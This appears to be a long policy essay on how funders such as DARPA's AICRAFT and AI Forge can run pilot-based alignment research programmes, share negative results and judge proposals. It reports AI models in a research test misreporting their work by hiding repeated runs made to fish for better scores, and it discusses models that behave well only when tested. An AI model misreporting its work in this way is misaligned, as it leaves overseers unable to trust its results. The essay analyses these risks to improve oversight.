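One opponent of war objected to the announcement on moral grounds, arguing that armed forces are the worst possible users of AI, that aligning a system with a military makes it more dangerous to everyone else, and that a forum on AI safety shouldn't welcome such an offer. Defenders of the scheme replied that DARPA was paying for basic research, in the same budget category as NSF grants. They added that the Pentagon would build AI systems anyway, and worse ones if alignment researchers stayed away.

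The reply shows fairly well that the six researchers would not be designing weapons. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because AE Studio promoted AICRAFT partly by arguing that armed forces can't deploy AI systems that behave unpredictably. Research that makes those systems more reliable may also help armed forces deploy them sooner. Someone who opposes that deployment has a consistent reason to refuse the money, even if the research itself is harmless.

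Other people asked practical questions, including who would own the code and data. One asked who would judge the proposals and what the judges believed about alignment, since a judge who wants more reliable chatbots will choose different ideas from one who wants to align superhuman programmers. AE Studio answered that its own staff would judge them. It said it wanted ideas that had a large potential benefit and would otherwise go untested, and it set no limit on the approach.

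AE Studio therefore chooses the ideas, tests them, reports the results and recommends which ones should continue. It would presumably do the extended work too, so it gains when a pilot passes. This could raise the share of useless ideas that pass, and the value of pilots depends most on that share. DARPA makes the final decision, which offers some protection. DARPA could add more protection by paying an alignment researcher with no stake in the work to examine the data before each recommendation.

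### How long funders take to decide

A two-week pilot saves little time if the researcher has to wait six months for permission to start. The table compares how long several funders took to make decisions, though they measured from different starting points.

| Grant or programme | Measured from | Measured to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute | First conversation | Approval | 12 days |
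| AICRAFT | Application deadline | Decision | About 4 weeks (planned) |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | First conversation | Confirmation | 6 weeks |
| Alignment Project | Opening of the call | Announcement of winners | 29 weeks |
| AI Forge | Publication of its challenges | No announced award by 25 November | More than 25 weeks |

Coefficient Giving was quick partly because it considered one strong candidate at a time. The Alignment Project had to choose among hundreds of applicants, many of them strangers, so some of the extra time it took gave it a wider choice.

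Contracts cause delays, as review does. An AI Forge winner with partners at a second university needs a contract with that university as well as one with Riverside Research. GovSignals advises teams to prepare their subcontracting procedures in advance. AICRAFT also requires researchers who have an employer to be able to sign a subcontract with AE Studio.

For security, AI Forge's universities must also get foreign participants approved and meet a federal standard for protecting contract information. A university can apply while it is still setting up the necessary systems, but doing so might delay its award.

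Getting access to computing can also cause delays. AI Forge sets no fixed limit, so each team has to estimate and justify the computing or model credits it needs, and someone then has to arrange access. AE Studio can provide AICRAFT's computing through cloud accounts, which should be quicker for a modest experiment.

If a funder takes 29 weeks to approve a two-week pilot, research takes up about 6 per cent of the 31 weeks. If the follow-on money requires another competition of the same length, more than a year passes before the full project begins. A funder could avoid most of this delay by signing one contract that covers both the pilot and a possible extension, and by approving staff and computing for a group of researchers before choosing their ideas. The people who decide which pilots continue would also need authority to release the follow-on money.

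### How far AI can shorten the cycle

Faster experiments won't do much to speed up contracts and security checks, but they could make each pilot cheaper. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. It used eight open-ended problems in AI research, on subjects such as selecting training data and defending against hostile prompts. The model being tested chose what to try, and a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours over at most five days, which is about the size of a pilot.

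They also recruited 24 experts to attempt the problems under the same limits, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as that standard (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert, including pay. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

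The problems were unusually convenient because every proposed solution got a quick, accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Researchers testing ideas about honesty or hidden goals rarely have scores this quick and accurate, so the 2.3 figure is probably too optimistic for much of alignment research.

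Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. An AI model classified 540 final submissions from the models and about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts, and found no genuinely new component in any of them. But the human experts' submissions contained none either, so the problems may not have required one.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI that did require originality. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

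The models' reports were also misleading. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an AI system's research, which removes part of the saving.

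Misleading reports are especially harmful at a stage gate. Suppose AI cuts the price of each pilot in the earlier example from $40,000 to $4,000. The funder can then afford nine full projects, and will find about 2.4 useful ideas if 10 per cent of useless ideas pass the pilot. If inflated results let half of the useless ideas pass, the funder will find about 0.6 useful ideas, barely more than with no pilots.

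Rerunning the work is the best protection against errors. In Kanke's study, the evaluators deleted the results that came with each experiment and reran its evaluation on a clean machine. More than 40 researchers recently analysed 936 studies that AI agents had carried out over 12 weeks. Running the code and data exposed errors that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*. Rerunning mistaken code will still give the same wrong answer, so somebody also has to read the code.

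AI is less helpful for deciding which pilots to run. Kanke had the models rank their own proposals, then tested every proposal. A model's first choice was the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick would have been, but there was no evidence that it did better than the experiment the model had written first. On alignment and other safety proposals, the best model that Baig and colleagues tested agreed with experienced researchers' considered preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. For now, a funder should probably let people choose the pilots, or run them all if they are cheap enough.

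AI also can't yet do all the engineering in a pilot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. An AICRAFT pilot involves as much work as 15 to 30 such tasks, so at that rate engineers would have to help with about half of them. The rate doubled in seven months, however, so a funder that designs a programme around today's agents may soon be paying for engineers it doesn't need.

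AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both resulting papers. The agents had dropped promising directions because of poor early data and never returned to them. Funders who rush a stage-gate review could make the same mistake.

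### Why results on today's models may not last

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an alignment idea that passed a short test and then failed on a bigger model. In the experiment, a weak model taught a stronger one, as a stand-in for people overseeing AI systems more able than themselves. Researchers measured how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance each teaching method closed. Two people spent seven days improving existing methods and closed 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude then worked for another five days, for about $18,000, and closed 97 per cent.

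The best method also did well on mathematics problems that the copies hadn't seen, and moderately well on coding. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using its normal training system, it made no statistically significant difference. Anthropic cautions that this was one early trial with a simple way of scoring, and that the automated researchers tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given. A funder who saw only the 97 per cent result would have had good reason to approve a full project.

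A follow-up in August was more encouraging. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and brought that version's alignment scores close to those of the released model. The company didn't test whether the improvements would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a frontier company would normally want to do.

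So short tests can carry over to larger models, but not reliably, and a factor of 4.7 may not cover the next few years of progress. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's best guess, as reported in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This pace affects research too, as new frontier models came out before Epoch AI's team had finished writing up the results of its test.

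A pilot alignment project also can't reveal failures that today's models aren't capable of. For example, a model that can't tell a test from ordinary use can't behave well only during the test. An alignment intervention might therefore look perfect on that model and fail on a later one that can tell the difference.

Pilots can also make good ideas look bad. In 2022, Anthropic found that alignment training reduced the abilities of small models but improved those of large ones, so a cheap pilot on a small model could have led funders to reject a good idea. Funders can partly guard against both errors by testing each idea on models of several sizes. If the benefit shrinks as the models grow, they should be wary of paying for a full project even when the average result is good. They could also repeat old pilots, including some that failed, whenever a much stronger model becomes available. This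 would cost little more than the computing if the engineers had kept the code working.

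## Sharing partial and negative results

Engineers can repeat an old pilot on a stronger model only if someone recorded how it was run. Most pilots will fail or end unclearly, so much of a testing programme's output will be partial results, meaning negative, inconclusive or unfinished findings. These would still help others choose what to try.

### What a failed experiment is worth

Suppose ten teams each plan to spend $200,000 on the same idea, which doesn't work. If the first team reports its failure before the other nine begin, they save up to $1.8 million in total. Delay quickly reduces the saving. If one of the other teams starts each month and the report takes six months to appear, only three teams avoid the whole cost, which saves $600,000 plus whatever the other six haven't yet spent.

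A report can be worth writing even if few people are likely to need it. A report that costs $5,000 in staff time and could save one other team $200,000 pays for itself on average if the chance of that saving is above 2.5 per cent.

Unreported failures also make bad ideas look good. In the previous section's example, one in ten useless ideas passed its pilot. At that rate, if ten teams independently test the same useless idea, the chance that at least one pilot passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If only successful teams publish, a funder may see one promising result and none of the failures.

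But a negative report can also mislead, because the first team may have made a mistake. In the same example, 5 per cent of the ideas were useful and 30 per cent of the useful ones failed their pilots. One failure lowers the chance that an idea is useful from 5 per cent to about 1.7 per cent, so most teams should try something else. An idea that started with a 50 per cent chance would still have a 25 per cent chance after one failure, and would probably deserve a second test. Readers therefore need enough detail to judge whether the pilot failed because of the idea or because of a mistake in the experiment.

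### Why researchers leave them unwritten

Writing up partial or negative results takes work that benefits other teams. Authors also get little credit for negative findings. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) cites evidence that clinical trials with negative results receive between a tenth and a half as many citations as trials with positive ones.

Another obstacle to sharing these results is the time it takes to write them up. A one-week write-up makes a two-week pilot 50% longer, and the engineers may already have another project. A team may also prefer to let its rivals waste money repeating the failed work, or fear that its funder will hold the failure against it.

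Contracts can also make it harder to share results. In a notice to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA asked which government terms usually delay their contracts, and gave intellectual property rights and publication restrictions as examples. In a scheme like AICRAFT, where a company's engineers run the experiment, the researcher also needs to know who owns the code and data before promising to share them.

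### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Researchers in other sciences have measured how many negative results go unpublished. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, researchers published 98 per cent of antidepressant trials with positive results but only 48 per cent of those with negative results. At those rates, if 50 trials succeeded and 50 failed, readers would see 49 successes and 24 failures, and the drugs would appear to work in two-thirds of trials instead of half.

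Registered reports, a type of journal article, are meant to prevent this by settling publication before anyone knows the results:

1. Researchers send a journal their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis.
2. Reviewers suggest changes. If they approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds.
3. The researchers usually register the plan, either publicly or under a temporary embargo, and then run the study.
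4. Reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that the evidence supports their conclusions. The journal can't reject the paper because the result is disappointing.

The best-known test of the format, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021), looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 standard papers in psychology. The results supported that hypothesis in 96 per cent of the standard papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports.

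That gap probably overstates the effect of the format. Researchers who know that a journal will publish their study may test riskier hypotheses, and those who choose the format may already be more careful. Scheel and colleagues also drew their standard papers at random, without matching them to the registered reports by journal or topic.

*Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) made a closer comparison. It matched each of 170 registered reports from psychology, health and related fields with two standard papers from the same journal and period, and on similar topics where possible. On average, the results at least partly supported 46 per cent of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78 per cent of those in a standard paper. This gap is smaller but still large. The matching may not be the only reason it is smaller, because the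 study also counted every hypothesis in a paper, not just the first.

Evidence from parapsychology helps with the worry about riskier hypotheses. One parapsychology journal began publishing registered reports in 1976, long before mainstream journals did. If telepathy and similar powers don't exist, about 5 per cent of tests should look significant by chance at the usual threshold. *Registered reports*, an analysis of the journal's papers, found that 8.4 per cent of tests in the registered reports were significant, which is consistent with chance (95 per cent confidence interval 4.0 to 16.8 per cent). In the ordinary papers, 28.4 per cent were significant, and differences in topic did not explain the gap.

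Together these studies are good evidence that standard papers contain too many positive results, and reasonable evidence that registered reports contain fewer false positives. None of them measured whether other researchers saved time or money by reading the negative results.

The full format would also be awkward for an alignment pilot. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes rules that allow researchers to make only minor changes to an approved plan, and only with an editor's permission. Engineers running a two-week pilot may find a fault on the second day that requires a different experiment. Registered reports make more sense for a full project that tests a settled method, such as one that checks whether an alignment intervention still works on a much larger model. *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* reports that some funders and journals have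 tried reviewing a single plan together. A researcher who passed a stage gate could get both the follow-on money and a promise of publication from one such review.

### What a funder can require

A funder can get some of the same benefits for pilots without a journal. It can start by publishing a short entry for every project before work begins that states the idea, the planned test and the threshold for success. If no result follows, anyone can see that it is missing and ask for it.

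Researchers seldom register their study plans in advance unless someone requires it. *The Uptake of Preregistration* found registered plans for only 10 per cent of 2,006 sports science articles. In medicine, a US law of 1997 required researchers to register certain trials, and a public registry opened in 2000. By 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials.

The entry also has to be specific. O'Mahony cites a study of registered plans in which readers' agreement on how many hypotheses a plan contained was as low as 14 per cent. A team that registers "we will test whether the model becomes more honest" can still choose whichever honesty test gives the best score.

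At each stage gate, the funder can ask for a one-page report that others can use. A typical pilot report might give the idea, the main score and a recommendation. Another team would also want to know:

- which models the team used, and how large they were
- how many versions of the experiment it ran, including those it abandoned
- how much effort it put into improving the ordinary method it used for comparison
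- why it stopped, and what evidence would justify trying again.

The number of runs matters because a team that tries 20 versions and reports only the best can make a useless idea look promising. Both AI models in Epoch AI's test did something similar. Even a full report can't replace the code and data if the idea is a new training procedure or a way of selecting examples.

Funders can require grantees to release partial and negative results. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, is co-funding a call for proposals with Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions* requires anyone who takes Google.org's money to license their code under Apache 2.0, which lets others use and change it freely, within three months of creating it. Researchers who dislike the conditions can still get money from the other funders.

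It makes sense to count from when the code is created, because a rule that counted from publication would never apply to an experiment nobody wrote up. But a licence is only useful if people can find the code, so the funder should also name a public site where the team must deposit it.

Even deposited code may not work. Chambers and Tzavella describe an attempt to recalculate the results of 35 psychology registered reports that had open data and code. It succeeded for only 57 per cent of them. In an earlier study of ordinary articles, the figure was 31 per cent. A funder could pay an engineer to run the code in each deposit on a clean machine before accepting it.

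The simplest way to enforce these rules is to hold back some of the money. On a $200,000 grant, a funder might keep 5 per cent, or $10,000, until the report, code and data are public. That should be enough to make publishing them worth the effort without leaving a small nonprofit unable to pay its staff. The funder has to pay the same amount whether the project succeeds or fails, or it will encourage teams to exaggerate their results.

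### AI Forge's rules and record

In its June notice for the AI Forge programme, DARPA said it wanted universities to share intellectual property from their projects with the other forum participants, preferably under an open-source licence. It told universities that wouldn't accept shared intellectual property not to respond.

The later rules on GovSignals' forum site are more open. Projects should use permissive open-source licences. The rules encourage Apache 2.0 and allow similar licences with the government's approval. Teams must also disclose any earlier intellectual property they bring to the project. This protects later users, who might otherwise download a free tool and discover that it depends on a component they aren't allowed to use.

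GovSignals also promises a published record with basic information about each project, research discussions and "demonstrated outcomes". In August 2026 its counter of published outcomes was at zero, and a later version of its front page listed none either. AI Forge had not announced any projects, so the lack of outcomes is not evidence that teams are ignoring the rules. Projects get 12 months each, so final results are unlikely before late 2027.

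The questions and answers on the site cover licences in some detail, but not what a team should publish if its method fails, or by when. A record of "demonstrated outcomes" could easily end up including only successes. DARPA has time to fix this. It could require an entry for every project, including those that the council stops early, and publish interim findings while other teams can still use them.

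### Where small results can go

Many AI researchers would naturally post a pilot report on arXiv, a free online repository for papers that journals haven't yet reviewed. That has become harder because arXiv announced a limit of two submissions per person per calendar month, starting on 1 October (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). It received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these generated almost 9,000 support requests.

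Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while the repository improves its procedures and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Gault (2026) reported that the repository's volunteer moderators complain of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several papers.

The cap would rarely stop an alignment researcher with one pilot to report. According to The Insider, a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so 100 researchers could each post one pilot in the same month. A company that ran all 100 pilots and uploaded the reports from one account would need more than four years to post them.

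The standard for accepting papers is a bigger problem than the cap on submissions. "Thin" and "narrow" fairly describe a 60-hour test of one idea on one small model, even when the engineers did it well. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so a researcher with a larger paper to submit that month has good reason not to risk submitting a small one.

Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time now limits how much science enters the record, even though researchers with AI tools can get from a question to a result in days. This is a fair criticism if the repository is the only place to publish. But readers' time is limited too, and mixing thousands of small reports with full papers would make both harder to find. A separate place to publish small results seems better than asking volunteer moderators to check them all.

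Other repositories may not want them either. SocArXiv, which serves the social sciences, is willing to turn away work that would fit better elsewhere, and gives the example of aiXiv, a site that accepts papers produced by language models (Price, 2026). A careful experiment by human researchers might get less attention on aiXiv than it deserves.

Researchers can already post a failed idea on the Alignment Forum the day the experiment ends, and someone who tried the same thing can point out a mistake in the comments. However, popular writers get more attention, and a reader two years later may struggle to find every test of a given method. The Alignment Research Center's summary of failed contest proposals, grouped by approach, is a good model for making negative results easier to find.

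A research log, which engineers or AI agents can write as they go, takes even less work. It records the date and settings of every run and the reason for each change. Few people will read a whole log, but someone who doubts the one-page report can check it against the log.

The most practical arrangement is probably a public database, shared by several funders, with a page for each project that links to its log, code and data. If every page lists the idea, the model's type and size, the test and the result in the same format, a researcher can search for all the failed attempts at a method before proposing a new attempt. AI systems could draft the pages from the logs, though each project's researchers would have to correct them.

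### When to hold results back

Full openness has risks, because even a negative result can help developers build more capable models. Suppose a team tests a training change that it hopes will make a model more honest. Honesty doesn't improve, but the model learns its other tasks in half the time. The experiment has failed as alignment research, but AI developers would want to know about it. Reports of failed training methods can also save developers money, which they then spend on capabilities work.

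Other findings could help criminals. Reporting that a safeguard fails helps the people repairing it, but publishing the exact prompts that defeat it also helps anyone who wants dangerous instructions. Publishing a test in full can also make its later results unreliable, since developers may train new models on the questions, deliberately or by accident.

| Release | Who gets the result | Where it works best | Main drawback |
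|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everyone, immediately | Failed ideas that give no obvious help to attackers or developers racing for capability | Nobody can take it back |
| Delayed | Everyone, after a fixed period | A flaw that a company can repair | Other teams may repeat the work while they wait |
| Restricted | Approved people only | Details that would directly help someone cause serious harm | Outsiders can't check the result, and someone has to choose who gets access |

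Delaying publication is most useful when something will change in the meantime, such as a company fixing a fault. It helps little when the result is a training method that makes models more capable, because the method will probably be just as useful to developers six months later. In the example of ten teams, a six-month delay could cost other researchers up to $1.2 million.

Restricted release works only if it keeps the result from the people who might misuse it. Sharing a dangerous prompt only within AI Forge's forum would keep it from most criminals. But the forum is meant to include frontier companies, so sharing a faster training method there would give it to the developers best able to use it.

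A funder can often release part of a result. It could report that a safeguard failed, along with the kind of model and the number of attempts, but give the prompts only to the developer and a few approved researchers. Other teams would still learn not to rely on the safeguard.

Researchers shouldn't decide alone whether to publish or withhold a result, because they may want the credit for publishing or an excuse to hide a failure. Companies may want to suppress embarrassing findings about their products, and a government laboratory that depends on their goodwill may be tempted to help them. Funders also have a reason to hide failures, since a long list of them can make their programme look bad.

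The best default is full release, with a small panel to consider exceptions. The panel should include an alignment researcher, a security specialist and someone who understands how developers train frontier models, and none of them should work for the funder, the grantee or a company whose model is involved. Anyone on the project could refer a result to the panel, which would have perhaps 30 days to decide. If the panel missed its deadline, the team could publish ordinary results, but details that could help someone build a weapon should stay private until the panel decides. The government would need the final say over classified information.

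Whenever the panel withholds something, the database should still list the project, a general reason for withholding, and a date for reconsidering the decision. Otherwise a funder could hide an embarrassing failure by calling it dangerous, and nobody outside would know to ask about it.

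## Choosing and judging work as budgets grow

Even with a complete record of failures, a funder couldn't tell which apparent successes will keep working on more capable systems, because no present test can show this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can safely put a very advanced AI system in a position to cause serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the system they care about. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) adds that no general theory connects success on a substitute to success on the real objective, and that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between the two.

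Most sciences eventually correct their bad judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory led them to drop the idea. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because the event that exposes their mistake could be the release of a misaligned system. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worry mainly about research by AI agents, but they expect people to make such errors too. They list dividing resources between research directions, a funder's main job, among the tasks that people judge badly.

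### Publications, reputations and benchmarks

Funders mostly rely on publications, reputations and benchmarks. Counting publications can mislead, because if ten papers test ten methods on the same small model with the same honesty test, any fault in the model or the test affects all ten papers. A reputation is good evidence of skill but weak evidence that a new idea is right, and newcomers don't have one.

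Funders also rely on these signals because they are short of time. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) was written by an adviser on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, who worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025. The adviser still didn't have time to investigate every promising application seriously, and so used rules of thumb.

Benchmarks, the standard tests that give each model a score, look more objective but often don't measure how serious a failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent score safety only as pass or fail. On such a test, a rude remark could count as much as instructions for a weapon.

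### Relabelling

Applicants to a funder of alignment research can present capability work as alignment work. Some will do this cynically, and others because they believe that smarter models are safer.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easily benchmarks let this happen. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on safety. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean the two rankings were identical, and −100 per cent that one was the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another.

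| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress in overseeing very capable systems | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
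| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions back | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability, so a company could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model, and a grantee could do the same and report progress on safety. The choice of formula also matters. Of two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, one had a 95.5 per cent correlation with plain accuracy and the other only 20.1 per cent.

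A safety property can still matter when its benchmark scores correlate highly with general ability, and a researcher can still deserve credit for raising one model's score without changing that ability. Ren and colleagues reply that people soon ignore rules about how to use a benchmark. But they go too far in concluding that alignment theory is "counterproductive" as a guide to research. Much of that theory concerns systems far more capable than the chat models of 2024, so correlations among those models aren't enough to judge its value.

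Later studies have found more problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Scores on one widely used test of social bias agreed more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias test companies report for a new model.

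A headline score can also reward a model that makes no judgement. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents' behaviour are safe. Always answering "unsafe" earned 0.690 out of 1, a higher score than five of the 21 real models achieved. The study also shows that small samples can mislead. Among seven models, those that did well on one safety measure seemed to do badly on another (a correlation of −0.64), but the pattern disappeared with 18 models (+0.02).

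*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) is more encouraging. It tested 37 alignment behaviours and found that they tend to occur together, so there may be something like general alignment to measure. It also cites a benchmark on which honesty doesn't correlate with capability. However, a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could also score well on all 37.

Funders can make relabelling harder by asking grantees to compare their method with the same amount of ordinary extra training on an identical model. If the method raises a model's honesty score from 60 to 70 and ordinary training does too, the method has added nothing. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes two more checks: a test that the people or AI systems developing the method never see, and separate tests of general ability. These checks would catch a lot of relabelling,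 but they can't show that the method will work on a much stronger model.

### How well reviewers choose

Funders usually rely on expert review when measures are weak, but the best evidence from other sciences is discouraging. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They compared 43 reviewers' scores and written comments on 25 applications and found no agreement about quality. An application's fate appeared to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

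According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), the NIH had eventually funded all of the applications in the study, some at once and others after revision. This limits the study's findings, because the reviewers were trying to separate good applications from very good ones, which is harder than spotting bad ones.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, avoided this limit by using real reviews of everything that reached four Norwegian funders, about 135,000 reviews in all. They measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that scores reflect only differences between applications. A single review scored between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews helps, according to a standard formula:

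reliability of *k* reviews = *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the reliability of one review. At the Research Council of Norway, *r* was 0.23. Three reviews would then give 0.47, and it would take 11 to pass 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability. The other funders would have needed between 8 and 14.

Alignment funders can't get eleven reviews of every proposal. For 3,200 proposals, that would take 35,200 reviews, or about 57 for each of the roughly 620 technical staff in AI safety worldwide. Choosing reviewers more carefully may not help much. Only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers, and specialists disagreed with one another about 15 per cent more than other reviewers did.

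Reviewers don't always disagree this much. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* found high agreement in a large European scheme. But the little evidence from AI safety comes from Baig's study of research proposals, and it looks more like Pier's results. Discussion brought Baig's reviewers closer together, but another group might have settled on a different answer, because earlier work by Pier's team found that discussion increased disagreement between panels.

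### Funding people for longer

A funder that can't judge projects could pick good researchers and let them choose the projects. In 1980 NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi spent most of the grant on it anyway, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American nonprofit, appointed between 1993 and 1995. The institute typically supported a researcher for five years, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first renewal, when it ended about 16 per cent of appointments. It ended 28 per cent of the remainder at the second. Researchers who lost their appointments got two more years of funding while they looked for other support.

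The study compared 69 Hughes researchers with 348 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, adjusting for differences in their earlier records. The prizewinners relied mainly on NIH grants, which were shorter and tied to specific projects. The Hughes appointment raised the number of papers researchers published by 39 per cent and nearly doubled the number in the most-cited 1 per cent. Hughes researchers also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, as one would expect of people taking bigger risks.

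Nobody assigned the researchers at random, so the Hughes panel may have spotted people who were about to do their best work. Hughes researchers also had more money and published no more papers per dollar. The study covers only exceptional scientists, so it doesn't support giving five free years to every newcomer.

The Hughes researchers pulled ahead only after four or five years, a long wait for an alignment funder who expects superintelligence sooner. Citations also measure influence on other scientists, not whether the work is right about future AI systems. The results still make a reasonable case for giving long, flexible support to a few proven researchers, especially theorists, whose work is poorly suited to short milestones.

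### When more money attracts more proposals

Reviewers who do fairly well with a small competition can do badly with a large one, even if their judgement doesn't get worse. Suppose a call attracts 800 proposals, as the Alignment Project's did, and 100 of them are good. The reviewers accept 60 per cent of good proposals and 5 per cent of poor ones. The funder then raises the budget, and 3,200 proposals arrive. Most of the people with good ideas had already applied, so only 150 of these are good.

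| | Small call | Large call |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 800 | 3,200 |
| Good proposals | 100 | 150 |
| Good proposals accepted (60%) | 60 | 90 |
| Poor proposals accepted (5%) | 35 | About 153 |
| Share of awards that are good | 63% | 37% |

The larger call funds 30 more good projects, but needs about 148 more awards to do it. At £450,000 an award, each additional good project costs about £2.2 million, compared with £0.7 million in the small call. To keep 63 per cent of awards good, reviewers would have to cut their acceptance of poor proposals from 5 per cent to 1.7 per cent while reading four times as many. These numbers are illustrative, and the outcome depends mostly on who the new applicants are. A call that attracted several hundred strong mathematicians would do much better.

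### Wentworth's warning

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the damage would go well beyond wasted money and would rather have no public funding at all. In a forum debate, Wentworth predicted that if a government spent $100 billion a year on alignment, people whose projects were alignment research in name only would soon make up more than 90 per cent of the field. They would then review papers, train newcomers and advise on grants, so the field's standards would drift away from what is useful. Good researchers would have trouble finding one another.

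He compared alignment to cancer research, where politicians who couldn't judge the science also spent heavily on it. Clinical trials eventually show whether a cancer drug works, but alignment has no equivalent, so useless work could continue for much longer.

Several people disagreed. One observed that even a very wasteful system produces more than a few hobbyists do, and that private grantmakers also judge mostly by superficial signs. Another argued that universities have long used public money for specialised research that politicians don't understand. France, for example, funds many permanent posts in mathematics and is exceptionally strong in the subject. But mathematicians can check a proof, whereas alignment researchers also have to ask whether the mathematics describes real AI systems.

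Wentworth's argument is about spending too much, too quickly and with poor selection, so it also applies to philanthropies, which may soon have far more to give. A philanthropy that spent $100 billion in a hurry would attract the same applicants, while a government that spent £27 million through expert reviewers did not overwhelm the field. Wentworth also conceded that, leaving aside any boost to AI capabilities, a large amount of badly directed money might still do some good on balance. The argument is a strong reason not to multiply a budget fiftyfold in a year, but a weak reason to refuse public money at today's scale.

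### Are people or money scarcer?

How fast a budget can grow without much waste depends on the field's absorptive capacity, which is how much new money it can turn into good work in a given time. More money can quickly buy computing power, but it can't quickly buy access to companies' private models or produce experienced researchers, people who can manage them, or staff who can judge grants.

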